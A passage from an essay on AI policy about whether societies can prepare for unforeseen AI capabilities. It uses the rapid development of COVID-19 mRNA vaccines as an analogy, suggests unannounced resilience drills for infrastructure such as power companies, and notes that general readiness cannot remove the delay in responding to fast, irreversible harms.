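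The main objection is that a society can't prepare for capabilities nobody has seen. Someone preparing for advanced AI in 2015 might have worried about robots and paid little attention to programs that write. Early laws can lock in the wrong definition, as the history of compute thresholds suggests, and spending on imaginary dangers leaves less money for real ones.

This argument is persuasive for specific defences, since no one can write a software fix for an unknown flaw or a law about an unknown weapon, but less so for the general ability to respond. Nobody had seen the virus that causes COVID-19 before 2020, but scientists had spent years developing mRNA vaccines and studying related coronaviruses. That work let them design a vaccine within days of reading the virus's genetic sequence, and regulators began to authorise vaccines before the end of the year. Many of Toner's suggestions are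 similarly general. Stockpiles of protective equipment, disease monitoring and plans for recovering from a large cyberattack would be useful whether or not AI caused the emergency.

Governments can also test a general ability before they need it. They could hold an unannounced drill in which a power company loses its computers, and measure how long the company takes to restore supply. A company that needs three weeks in the drill is unlikely to restore supply in two days during an attack. The results would give measured values for *N* and *D*, at least for the threats the organisers had thought of.

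The vaccines also show the limits of this kind of preparation. Even with years of groundwork and unusually fast approval, they took most of a year to arrive, and more than a million people died in the meantime. General readiness shortens the delay in responding to a surprise but can't eliminate it, so it helps least with harms that are both fast and irreversible.
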